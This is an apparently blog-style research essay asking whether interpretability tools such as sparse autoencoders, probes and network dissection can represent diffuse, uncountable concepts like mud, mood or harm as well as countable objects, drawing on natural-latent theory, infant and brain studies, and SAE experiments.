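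The goal of making diamond carries over fairly well when an AI's model changes to nuclear physics, because the AI can count carbon atoms as before once somebody has specified what a carbon atom is in the new model. A goal involving something with no smallest unit can't be carried over this way, but it doesn't always need to be. As Laycock points out, people can determine a quantity by measuring instead of counting. An AI storing water could weigh it, and the weight would be the same whether its model describes the water as a continuous fluid, as molecules or as bucketfuls.

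Harm has no unit and no agreed measure. An AI told to minimize the number of harms could count more of them in the same burglary if its model became more detailed, even though nobody was worse off. A goal about harm therefore needs a rule for adding harms up, and that rule has to come from human values, which the diamond example deliberately leaves out.

Programmers could attach a goal without using units, for example by defining diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and harm as whatever causes injuries, complaints and apologies. The AI could use these definitions to look for diamond or harm, but not to measure how much it had found. The definitions are also ambiguous, because glass can cause a picture that looks like one of a diamond. The AI could ask its programmers about such cases if it could still identify its programmers after its ontology had changed.

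### Translating states instead of objects

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an explicit procedure for moving a goal from one ontology to another. In this procedure, an ontology is a finite set of states the world could be in, along with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent observes in each state. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of the old ontology, O₀.

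When the agent adopts a new ontology, O₁, it needs a map φ from new states to old ones. Where no single old state fits, φ assigns probabilities to several. The new goal is U ∘ φ. To evaluate a new state, the agent translates it back into the old ontology and looks up its utility. If φ gives several possible old states, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

The procedure finds φ and a second map in the opposite direction by testing how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, it translates a state in the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction, and the predicted observations should also match. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

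De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four locations and whose utility function assigns 1 to the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one that has five locations. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and the other locations got 0, as common sense would suggest.

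Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations. The same map would give the fourth of the five new locations a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. A goal that each old location either met or didn't would now have a borderline case. The procedure can handle this because it works with numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1.

This procedure doesn't require objects. It refers to states of the whole world, and a utility function over such states could depend on a room's temperature or atmosphere. In de Blanc's own example of a goal in crisis, an agent meant to keep a region at a particular temperature has moved to a quantum model that may not mention atoms at all. The procedure does need a finite list of states, and that list quickly becomes too long. A world with thirty independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and somebody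 has to assign a utility to each.

Objects are useful here as a shorthand. The one-line rule "Count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours" replaces an immense table, and nobody has a comparable rule for harm. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and leaves continuous models to others.

### Which concepts are sure to have a counterpart?

One can ask which individual concepts must have a counterpart in another agent's ontology, rather than how to translate a whole ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) answer this in *Natural Latents* for two idealized agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent also uses a latent variable, a quantity it infers instead of observing (unlike an SAE latent, the variable needn't belong to a dictionary). Whether Alice can be certain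 that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, depends on two conditions.

- A variable **mediates** between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known. If a die has an unknown bias, early rolls help to predict later ones, but they stop helping once somebody knows the bias.
- A variable is **redundant** over X₁ and X₂ if either of them alone is enough to work it out. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame.

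A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The central theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant variable. Suppose Alice's variable A is redundant, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and Bob's variable B mediates. Given the value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to A, and two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. So A has only one possible value for each value of B, which means that B determines A.

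Bob's variable mediates by assumption, because he uses it to explain the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable, A, is a natural latent, she can translate it into Bob's terms. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since anyone who knows X₁ already has whatever it can reveal about X₂. For Alice's guarantee of translation to cover that choice, X₁ alone must determine A. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine A too, which makes A redundant.

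Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and the errors are measured in bits. An unseen fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so seeing that batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted. This is the redundancy error, and the mediation error here is zero. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted.

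The theorem guarantees only that some function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. That function could be very complicated, so a simple probe might still fail. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't apply to any part of the world that an AI predicts much better than people do. In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they didn't know how to relax that requirement gracefully.

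### Temperature and stuff

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two chunks of the gas some distance apart is enough to work out the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining the other. Temperature has no edges and can't be counted, yet it fits the theory better than most objects do.

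Redundancy also looks a lot like divisiveness. Any part of a gas at 20 degrees is itself at 20 degrees, down to some minimum size, since a single molecule doesn't have a temperature. Coin tosses have a similar limit. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier explainer of the theory, shows that three tosses of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, because one toss reveals too little about the bias. With two batches of 500 tosses, the bias is a natural latent.

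The resemblance ends there, because divisiveness depends on whether a concept is true of the parts, while redundancy depends on what can be inferred from them. "Weighs less than a tonne" is divisive, but a loose brick isn't enough to tell whether the wall it came from weighs less than a tonne. Conversely, the DNA in a hair is enough to tell that it came from a dog, although a hair is not a dog. Mediation has no counterpart among the tests for stuff, since it concerns the information that parts share.

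Amounts are usually not redundant, even for stuff. You can tell the temperature of a gas from a cupful, but not how many litres there are. Likewise, a chip from a stone can show that the stone is diamond, but not how big it is. The amount of diamond, which the AI in Arbital's example is meant to maximize, is therefore not a natural latent over pieces of diamond, even if the kind of material is. Atmosphere is similar, since a gloomy paragraph can reveal the mood of a chapter but not its length.

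The theory derives objects rather than starting from a list of them. The explainer treats a wooden chair as a case where two natural latents, position and shape, occur together. If you know the chair's shape, you can work out where all its parts are from the position of one, so position is redundant over the parts at any one time. The shape stays the same, so it is redundant over different times. If a gas freezes solid, the variables worth tracking change from temperature and pressure to position and shape.

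The search does assume a division into parts, and Alice and Bob have to agree on it. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds share a notion of which events are close together in space and time, which is a much weaker assumption than a shared list of objects. The post's model of a moving teacup begins with particles, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest rewriting it to describe what happens at each place instead of what happens to each particle.

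The teacup model handles counting badly. If there are several cups in the room, its definition of shape yields a single variable that summarizes all of them, where people would want one for each cup. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the model's gaps, along with nouns for things that aren't rigid. This suggests that the approach doesn't presuppose countable objects, since an approach that did should handle two cups more easily than the warmth of a room.

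Vagueness causes less trouble because, on the explainer's account, a category such as "dog" is a cluster of similar cases defined by the cluster's general statistics, so nobody has to draw an exact boundary around it. Lorell tested how stable such clusters are by running the same clustering program from two different starting points on a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. A flower's label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing its label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other.

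Somebody still had to choose those four measurements. A commenter on the explainer objects that people only know to look at fur and barking because they already have the concept of a dog. Wentworth answers that fur, barking and genome all pick out roughly the same animals, so the choice matters little. That is plausible for dogs but less so for harm, because sorting cases by injury, by consent or by breach of the law gives quite different groups.

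### Eddies

An eddy in a river is a good test because it is neither quite an object nor quite stuff. Physics Today's *The squeezes, stretches, and whirls of turbulence* defines eddies as localized rotations in a flow. Water keeps passing through an eddy, so it isn't made of any particular water, and it has no surface where it stops. Eddies also contain smaller eddies, which the meteorologist Lewis Richardson described in a 1922 rhyme as big whirls that have little whirls. So "eddy" isn't quantized, even though it is a count noun, because part of an eddy can also be an eddy.

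Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, argue that a theory of word meaning should cover fluid structures such as eddies. They suggest that an eddy has a shape and a path much as a teacup does, though the description needs some adjustment because an eddy isn't rigid. They also claim, more broadly, that every type of structure natural in a fluid should match a type of meaning that language already has, such as the meaning of a noun, verb or short phrase. A structure that matched none of these would refute one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds in the same world would arrive at largely the same concepts.

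In the replies, the commenter tailcalled doubts that the theory would pick out eddies. Boulders are common, large and long-lasting, so an observer gathers plenty of evidence about them, while eddies are rarer, more varied and short-lived. In a fluid, tailcalled expects the theory to find temperature, pressure and the direction of flow instead. Wentworth answers that an eddy needn't last long, because if a random quarter of a video of one is covered, a viewer can guess fairly well what is underneath.

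The covered video illustrates a weaker kind of redundancy than the one in the theorem, because the viewer uses everything outside the covered quarter, whereas the theorem requires each part to be enough on its own. According to the explainer, this weaker condition gives looser bounds. Tailcalled accepts that eddies may qualify as natural latents but raises another problem. If somebody points at the video and says "eddy", the listener could take the word to mean the water or the centre of the whirl. Moods raise the same problem, since a reader who is shown a gloomy chapter could take "gloomy" to refer to its weather.

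Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, points out that some concepts may be natural only for minds with more working memory than people have. People have watched the weather throughout their history, so if weather simulations rely on concepts that most people find confusing, that would be evidence that such concepts exist. For now, the case for eddies rests on intuition. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, expects that a mature version of the theory could settle the question about fluids by running a large simulation and checking whether the theory recovers the concepts that engineers use.

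### A mood and a blocked drain

Two small models show which kinds of diffuse concept the guarantee covers. In the first, a chapter is either gloomy or cheerful, with equal probability. Each sentence matches the mood of the chapter with probability 0.9, independently of the other sentences. A reader who sees one sentence is left with this much uncertainty about the mood:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

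That is nearly half of the original one bit, so the mood is not redundant over single sentences. But the majority among five sentences is wrong less than 1% of the time, which leaves at most about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the mood, or about 0.04 for a reader who keeps the exact tally. Mediation holds exactly, because the sentences are independent given the mood.

Suppose Alice's variable is the mood and Bob's variable mediates perfectly. If X₁ and X₂ are single sentences, the theorem allows up to 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the mood given Bob's variable. The mood has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so this guarantees almost nothing. If X₁ and X₂ are five-sentence passages, the limit falls to 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 bits, so Bob's variable must contain nearly all the information about the mood, whatever else it contains.

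In real chapters, neighbouring sentences often share a joke or a description, though one can choose passages further apart, as one does with chunks of gas. Two passages also share characters and a style, so mood alone won't mediate between them. This doesn't undo the guarantee, which needs only redundancy from Alice's variable and mediation from Bob's. A mood that changes halfway through is a bigger problem, because a passage from the first half then reveals little about the second.

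In the other model, two flatmates try to clear the same blocked drain without telling each other. Each tosses a fair coin to choose between bleach and an acidic descaler. Two doses of the same product do no harm, but bleach and acid together give off chlorine, which is poisonous. If X₁ and X₂ are the two choices, written as 0 or 1, then harm is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

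H = X₁ ⊕ X₂

Knowing that one flatmate used bleach leaves the probability of chlorine at one half, so the full one bit of uncertainty remains and redundancy fails completely. Mediation also fails, because the choices are independent only until the outcome is known. If there was chlorine and one flatmate used bleach, the other must have used acid. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a post by Ruthenis, uses the exclusive-or as the typical example of synergistic information, which is found only in a combination of parts and not in any part alone.

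Because the two choices are independent, Bob can predict them well without a latent variable. If he does, he agrees with Alice about everything they both observe, but his model contains nothing that her concept of chlorine could be translated into.

Most dangerous combinations are less extreme. Suppose harm requires two ingredients, each present half the time. The uncertainty about harm starts at 0.81 bits, and checking one ingredient reduces it to 0.5 bits on average, so each ingredient alone gives some information about harm. Harm can also be inferred from its effects. If Alice and Bob observe the smell in the bathroom and the coughing next door, each points to chlorine, and the gas may be close to a natural latent over the two observations. A model trained on accounts of accidents could learn the concept from such effects. But a monitor has to recognize the danger from the two bottles,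 before these effects appear.

The guarantee covers the mood of a chapter, which has no edge and no natural unit, but not chlorine in a bathroom, which is easy to define and which chemists can test for. The guarantee fails because of non-locality, and concepts with clear boundaries, such as checkmate, can be non-local too. Ruthenis observes that nobody can recognize even a dog from one of its atoms.

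Using larger parts solves the problem for the dog, as it did for the mood, because a dog has many pieces that each show what it is. In the drain example, a part that includes both bottles reveals the harm, but there is no second such part to compare it with, so larger parts don't help. Ruthenis proposes adding each combination to the model as a separate variable and then looking for redundancy as before. For two coin tosses, this would mean using three bits where two are enough, a form of double counting that Ruthenis acknowledges but doesn't resolve.

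### Shared concepts or shared data?

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice. Children learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide the world much as adults do. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and different networks often have similar internal representations.

Networks may develop similar concepts because they all learned from data that people produced, and not because of the structure of the world. Their photographs show what people chose to photograph, and their text uses human categories. Defenders of convergence can answer that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would eventually lead to the same concepts. But people also designed the instruments that collect this data and chose what to point them at.

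The theorems don't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because they assume agreement about predictions, whatever explains it. For harm and atmosphere, shared data is even an advantage, because these are human concepts and representing them can help a model predict human writing. The explainer makes a related point about laws. People can change their laws, but while courts and police follow the present ones, even an alien would need those laws to predict what courts and police do.

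A commenter on the explainer notes that if "good" is a natural concept, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". Similarly, a model of human writing has uses for concepts of both what is harmful and what people would call harmful, and someone who finds one may mistake it for the other. This problem is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge. If future systems learn mainly from simulations or sensor readings rather than human writing, they might predict the flow of chlorine through a building very accurately without needing a concept of harm.

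## Do neural networks represent stuff differently from things?

The theory of natural latents doesn't imply that stuff is harder to represent than things, but only experiments can show how networks represent them. Researchers have tested the distinction more directly in people than in networks, and those studies show what a good test of a network would need.

### Infants and piles of sand

By the age of five months, babies expect liquids and solids to behave differently. *Concepts of objects and substances in language* (Rips and Hespos, 2019) reviews experiments in which babies watched a moving glass that held either a liquid or a similar-looking solid. When somebody then upended the glass, the babies expected the liquid to pour out and the solid to tumble out. Babies of this age also expect a cup of sand poured behind a screen to form one pile, not two.

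An earlier review by Rips and Hespos, *Divisions of the Physical World* (2015), reports that infants can keep track of up to three hidden objects but lose track of the number of sand piles in the same situation. The review suggests that babies know how sand behaves but have trouble treating a portion of it as an object. If so, a counting test will underrate what babies know about stuff. A test of a neural network could underrate how well it represents stuff in the same way.

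Babies may also recognize clear examples of objects and substances without having the general concepts. Solid substances pose a further problem. Rips and Hespos give the example of a table made entirely of wood, where every visible bit of the table is also a bit of wood, so looking at it can't separate the two concepts.

### Things and stuff in the brain

In *Dissociable cortical regions represent things and stuff in the human brain*, Paulun, Pramod and colleagues (2025) scanned 28 adults, 14 in each of two experiments. The participants watched four-second animations of rigid objects, squishy objects, liquids or grains going down stairs, hitting an obstacle or tilting back and forth in a container. They were asked only to spot a colour change, not to think about the materials.

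The researchers focused on two areas that earlier studies had tested almost entirely with rigid objects. The lateral occipital complex responds to three-dimensional shape, and a network in the frontal and parietal lobes is active when people judge, for example, whether a tower of blocks will fall. Both areas responded to all four kinds of material. The frontal and parietal network responded somewhat more strongly to things than to stuff (0.73 against 0.56 in the first experiment, and 0.46 against 0.39 in the second). The lateral occipital complex as a whole showed no significant difference.

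A finer analysis found eleven small regions that preferred things and two that preferred stuff. The researchers used half of each participant's data to locate these regions and the other half to check that the preferences were real. Both areas had neighbouring subregions with opposite preferences. Averaging over the whole shape area had hidden this, and averaging over a whole layer of a neural network could hide a similar division.

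It is less clear what these regions compute. Computer games usually simulate solid objects as meshes and fluids as collections of particles, and Paulun and colleagues speculate that the brain may also use two formats. But stuff also looks different from things, and the researchers suspect that a third region, which seemed to prefer stuff, was responding to texture. It responded no more strongly to the materials than to a background with moving dots. The study used only visible materials, so it doesn't show how the brain handles harm or atmosphere.

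In *A world of things and stuff*, a commentary on the study, Hespos, Götz and Grootswagers suggest checking whether a dimension that separates things from stuff also emerges in AI models trained on images or video.

### Solids by shape, non-solids by material

A much older experiment shows that a network can learn something like the distinction between stuff and things. In 2005 the psychologists Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith trained small networks on vocabularies modelled on those of young children. Like two-year-olds, the networks extended the name of a new solid to other items of the same shape, and the name of a new non-solid to other items of the same material.

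The networks could learn this from regularities in the vocabulary, without a built-in concept of an object. However, the researchers had described each item by its shape, material and solidity, so the networks didn't have to discover these features. Children also know more words for things than for stuff. In a study that Rips and Hespos cite, about 50% of the nouns known to children aged 17 to 33 months were count nouns for solid things, and only 5% were mass nouns for non-solids. A learner with that vocabulary gets far more practice with things, so a later difference in how it handles things and stuff might come from practice alone.

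### Matching units to labels

Networks trained on photographs learn their own features. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked which human concepts match single units in these networks. They combined several collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden, which has six categories of label.

| Category | Number of labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
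| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

These add up to 1,376. A later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), gives the total as 1,197, perhaps because some words appear in more than one category.

The method measures how well the areas where each unit is most active match the labelled area for each concept. It first marks the 0.5% of positions, across all the images, where the unit is most active. The overlap score for a concept is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the total area that is marked, labelled or both, so a perfect match scores 1. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

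Detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. The mix also depended on training. Networks that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and one network trained to add colour to black-and-white images developed almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues used the same labels and score throughout, so these differences must come from the networks rather than from how they were measured.

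Comparisons between categories are much less reliable. The researchers summarize a layer by counting the different concepts its units match. Because there are only eleven colour concepts, fifty units that respond to colours can add at most eleven to the total, while fifty units that respond to objects can add fifty. The "objects" category also includes some concepts that are not things. Many of its labels come from a dataset called ADE, whose classes include sky, wall and road as well as person and car.

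The overlap score also penalizes concepts that cover a large area. If the eleven colours were equally common, each would fill about 9% of the dataset. A unit's marked area covers only 0.5%, so even a unit that marked only red could score no more than about 0.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.055, just above the 0.04 needed to count as a detector. A colour that filled more than 12.5% of the dataset could never have a detector, whereas an object that filled 0.5% could in principle score 1.

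Labels for scenes and textures cover whole images. If a unit detects kitchens by their stoves, and the stove takes up 3% of each picture, the unit would score 0.03 and fail even if it responded in every kitchen and nowhere else. For a wooden table, "wood" and "table" cover the same pixels, and a unit that matches both receives only the label with the higher score.

A check with human raters suggests that the available labels affected the results. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. Bau and colleagues note that Broden's colour and texture labels described only a minority of first-layer units well. Raters also agreed with one another less often about the first layer than the last, but this gap was much smaller (82% against 91%).

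A layer can also contain information about a concept that no single unit detects. When the researchers rotated a layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, the number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%, even though the layer contained exactly the same information as before.

### Newer tools for vision models

Researchers now often use SAEs to look for concepts in vision models, instead of checking single units. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model that divides each picture into 256 patches and computes an activation for each. A standard SAE encodes each patch separately and often splits one region, such as a lawn, between several latents. The researchers changed the training to encourage neighbouring patches to share latents,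 while leaving some latents free for local detail.

They used a score that helps to distinguish the SAE's failures from information missing in the network. For each labelled class, they found the SAE latent that best matched the class and divided its accuracy by that of a probe trained on the same activations. If the probe succeeds where the latent fails, the information is present but the SAE has not isolated it. With one common SAE design, the new training raised the average score from 57.5% to 65.4%, but reduced the share of variation in the activations that the SAE explained from 70.4% to 52.4%.

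So the SAEs missed information in the network, and changing the tool recovered some of it. The results don't show whether the SAEs missed more for stuff than for things, because Mencattini and colleagues averaged over classes of both kinds. Averaging the two kinds separately would be an easy first test, provided the comparison accounted for region size.

Their other evaluation would be less suitable for that purpose. A language model rated how completely and tightly each SAE latent's activity covered the "whole object", and it was instructed to give low marks to activity that filled the whole image. An SAE latent for fog could therefore get a low mark even if it was correctly active across an entire foggy picture.

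### Categories that nobody named in advance

Researchers can also test which categories emerge from a language model when they don't name the categories in advance. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) did this with two early language models, ELMo and BERT, in *Asking without Telling*. In one task, they trained a probe only to detect whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place or date. The probe could reach a positive answer through any of 32 unnamed classes, and the researchers then examined how it had used them.

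The probe gives a phrase one score per class, s₁ to s₃₂, and combines the scores into a probability of "yes":

P = S / (1 + S), where S = e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₃₂

Suppose there were only three classes and a phrase scored 2, −1 and −1. Then S = e² + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 8.12, and the probability of "yes" is 8.12 / 9.12 ≈ 0.89. The first class contributes 91% of S, so the phrase belongs mainly to that class. Training scores only the final yes or no, so any division into people and dates must come from the model's representations and how the probe groups them.

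ELMo's representations formed a clear class for people, while BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities but put dates in a separate class. In both models, numbers up to about seven fell into a different group from larger ones. The method produced these groups without being given the category names.

The method favours separate classes, however, because one training term rewards using many classes and another rewards assigning each phrase firmly to one. With neither term, the probe on BERT used the equivalent of about three classes. With only the first, it spread each phrase over about 31 of the 32 available classes on average. With both, it used the equivalent of seven classes and assigned nearly every phrase firmly to one. BERT's representations may support some broad groups without much help from these terms, but the finer division depended on the reward for firm assignments.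 The method could therefore split a concept that varies by degrees, such as how menacing a phrase is, into several classes.

Michael and colleagues didn't look for a division between mass and count nouns, but others could use their method to look for one. They would train the probe to recognize noun phrases in general, then check whether "mud" and "chair" fell into different classes.

### Do language models track countability?

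Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov (2024) ran the closest direct test in *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding*. They studied three models: FastText and SBERT, which learned from text alone, and CLIP, which learned from text and images. Each model produced vectors for phrases such as "3 apples" and "4 apples". The researchers started with 28,521 nouns and compared how sharply the models separated quantities for twelve classes, including substances, foods, animals and people.

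Linguists and psychologists have proposed scales of individuation, which rank kinds of things by how readily people see them as separate items, from substances at the bottom to people at the top. CLIP's ordering resembled these scales, with animals and people together at the top. SBERT's was similar but put animals in the middle. FastText's almost reversed the scales, with substances among the most individuated classes. This suggests that models can reflect how people individuate things, and that training on images may help.

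The measure has serious weaknesses, though. Every phrase combines a numeral with a plural, so a substance appears in forms like "7 sands". A model may treat such a phrase differently because it is odd or rare, rather than because sand lacks units. The direction of the score is also confusing. Tikhonov and colleagues expected a sharper contrast between five and six people than between five and six apples. But they rank classes with higher scores as more individuated, and by their own explanation a higher score means that neighbouring larger numbers are harder to tell apart.

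A newer paper, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), addresses the distinction between singular and plural, not between stuff and things. It lists plural nouns grouped by model component. One list contains mostly physical items, such as lamps, batteries and screws, while another includes journalists and poems along with feelings, memories and thoughts. But a plural ending is a poor guide to whether a noun refers to separate units. "Feelings" has a plural ending although feelings are hard to separate, and "furniture" has none although it consists of separate pieces. So a component that responded to plurals would not show that a model tracks whether something comes in countable units.

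### A fairer test

A fair test has to vary grammar and boundedness separately. "Shoes" and "footwear" can name the same items, as can "pots" and "pottery", so any difference in how a model represents the words in each pair can't come from the items. Other comparisons hold grammar constant. For example, "furniture" and "mud" are both mass nouns, but furniture comes in separate pieces and mud doesn't. *A dependently-typed calculus of event telicity and culminativity* (2025) points out that "round" in "round furniture" describes the separate pieces, and that "road" is a count noun without clear natural units.

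| | Natural units | No natural units |
|---|---|---|
| **Count noun** | shoe, pot, chair | fence, road, sequence |
| **Mass noun** | footwear, pottery, furniture | mud, ketchup |

Researchers should report the results for fences and mud separately, because only mud is stuff-like.

The words in each pair also need to match in other ways. "Footwear" is rarer and more general than "shoes", and only "shoes" is plural. Any of these differences could affect the result, so the test needs many pairs whose words are about equally common in both the model's training text and the SAE's. Pairs such as "shoe" and "shoes" would show how much the plural alone affects the result.

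To match label quality, several people would label each example independently, and the researchers would compare concepts on which the labellers agreed equally often. Each concept would need the same number of examples, including near misses such as wet clay for mud. In pictures, the researchers would also have to correct the overlap score for the area each concept covers.

They would then train a probe for each concept and find the SAE latent that matches it best. The invented scores below show four possible outcomes. Each cell gives the average for concepts with natural units, followed by the average for concepts without them. All the concepts have the same grammar.

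| Agreement between labellers | Probe | Best SAE latent | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.50 | The SAE |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.53 | The network, or a limit that both tools share |
| 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.53 | Possibly the labels |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.80 | No gap |

The first row would be good evidence that the SAE is biased, because people agree about both kinds of concept and the probe detects both equally well, but the SAE isolates only one kind. The evidence would be stronger if a redesigned SAE isolated both kinds equally well in the same network, as one trained with Mencattini and colleagues' new method might.

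In the second row, the SAE latent reaches about the same share of the probe's score for both kinds of concept, so the SAE adds no bias of its own. The network may represent unbounded concepts less clearly, but a simple probe and an SAE could also both miss the same information. To check, the researchers could try probes that combine several tokens or detect curved shapes. They could also ask the model questions about mud and about chairs. If it answered both equally well, it would have to represent mud somehow, and the tools would more likely be at fault. Worse answers about mud would make it more likely that the network represents mud less clearly.

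The result in the third row would be inconclusive until somebody improved the labels. If the gap then disappeared, poor labels would have caused it. If it remained, the second row would apply. The result in the fourth row would be evidence against a bias only if the test had enough pairs to detect a gap large enough to matter.

Grammar could be the cause instead. If the tools did worse on "footwear" than on "shoes", but no worse on "mud" than on "footwear", their performance would depend on a word's grammar rather than on whether the thing it names has boundaries.

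Researchers could extend the same design to harm, but matching would be harder. "Threats" and "intimidation" describe much of the same conduct with different grammar, but a threat can be a single sentence, while intimidation may build up over weeks. Labellers would also probably agree less about when intimidation begins than about whether a photograph shows mud.

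## Do sparse autoencoders assume that concepts can be counted?

Whether SAEs can find only concepts that can be counted depends on what their training rewards and how researchers interpret the resulting list of items.

### The training objective

An SAE rebuilds an activation x as a sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here m is the size of the dictionary, each d is an SAE latent's direction, with a length of one, and each z is its strength, which is never negative. The offset b is the same for every input. A small network called the encoder computes the strengths from x. In the common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

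‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

These are the two penalties described earlier, on reconstruction error and total strength. The researchers choose λ, the number that sets the balance between them. Raising λ leaves fewer SAE latents active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) training objective assumes that each activation can be rebuilt by adding up contributions from a few directions in a finite list. It doesn't restrict what those directions represent, so it doesn't rule out a latent for water or for gloom.

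An SAE latent can also represent an amount. Suppose an activation lies a distance s along one latent's direction and can be reconstructed from that latent alone. The strength that minimizes the objective is then s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.1, an activation at 2 gets a strength of 1.95, one at 0.5 gets 0.45, and one at 0.04 gets 0. The strengths therefore preserve differences of degree, except among the faintest cases. For a vague concept, the cutoff creates a sharp line that may not exist in the network, although it falls between faint and absent cases rather than through the middle of the borderline ones.

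Other versions of the SAE make different assumptions. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths on each input. If k is 64, a comma and the last word of a threat each get 64 active SAE latents, so the researchers fix in advance how many items an activation contains. Hindupur and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Refusal may break this assumption, since there is evidence that it varies along several dimensions. Two other common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, can use more SAE latents for some concepts than for others, but they assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest.

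### Taking the amounts away

If amounts did not matter, an SAE would lose nothing by recording only whether each item is on or off. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by forcing every strength to be 0 or 1. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of a network instead of rebuilding its input. A language model described each item, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the item was active.

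On average, the on-or-off items scored at least as well as ordinary ones. But the network predicted the next token less well when the researchers replaced the original part of the network with the on-or-off version than when they used the ordinary version. Some on-or-off items were also active almost constantly. One responded to more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary item responded to more than a tenth. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each item was active, the ordinary items scored slightly higher. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the low strengths had moved into the items that were almost always active.

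So the strength of an item's response matters to the reconstruction, but it doesn't always measure the concept the item is named after. One ordinary item responded strongly to explanatory comments in computer code and weakly to many kinds of unrelated text. If an item for harm behaved like this, a weak response could mean slight harm or something unrelated to harm.

### Is there a complete list?

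The strong feature hypothesis goes well beyond the SAE objective. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the whole network, and a model would have a definite number of concepts. The weak version allows for curved shapes, and for rules that a network follows without any activation representing them. SAEs can be useful even if only the weak version is true, but making a model safe by checking every item on the list would require something close to the strong version.

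Even if a network contains a definite list, the penalty can make an SAE learn a different one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six items, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination.

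Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and that the activation for a blue square is their sum. The six-item dictionary reconstructs it with two SAE latents and a total strength of 2. The nine-item dictionary needs only one SAE latent, at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the nine-item dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would favour a dictionary of 100 items, although 20 would be enough. Someone who read the 100 items as a list of the network's concepts would get the number wrong, and wouldn't learn that a blue square and a blue circle have anything in common.

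### Splitting and absorption

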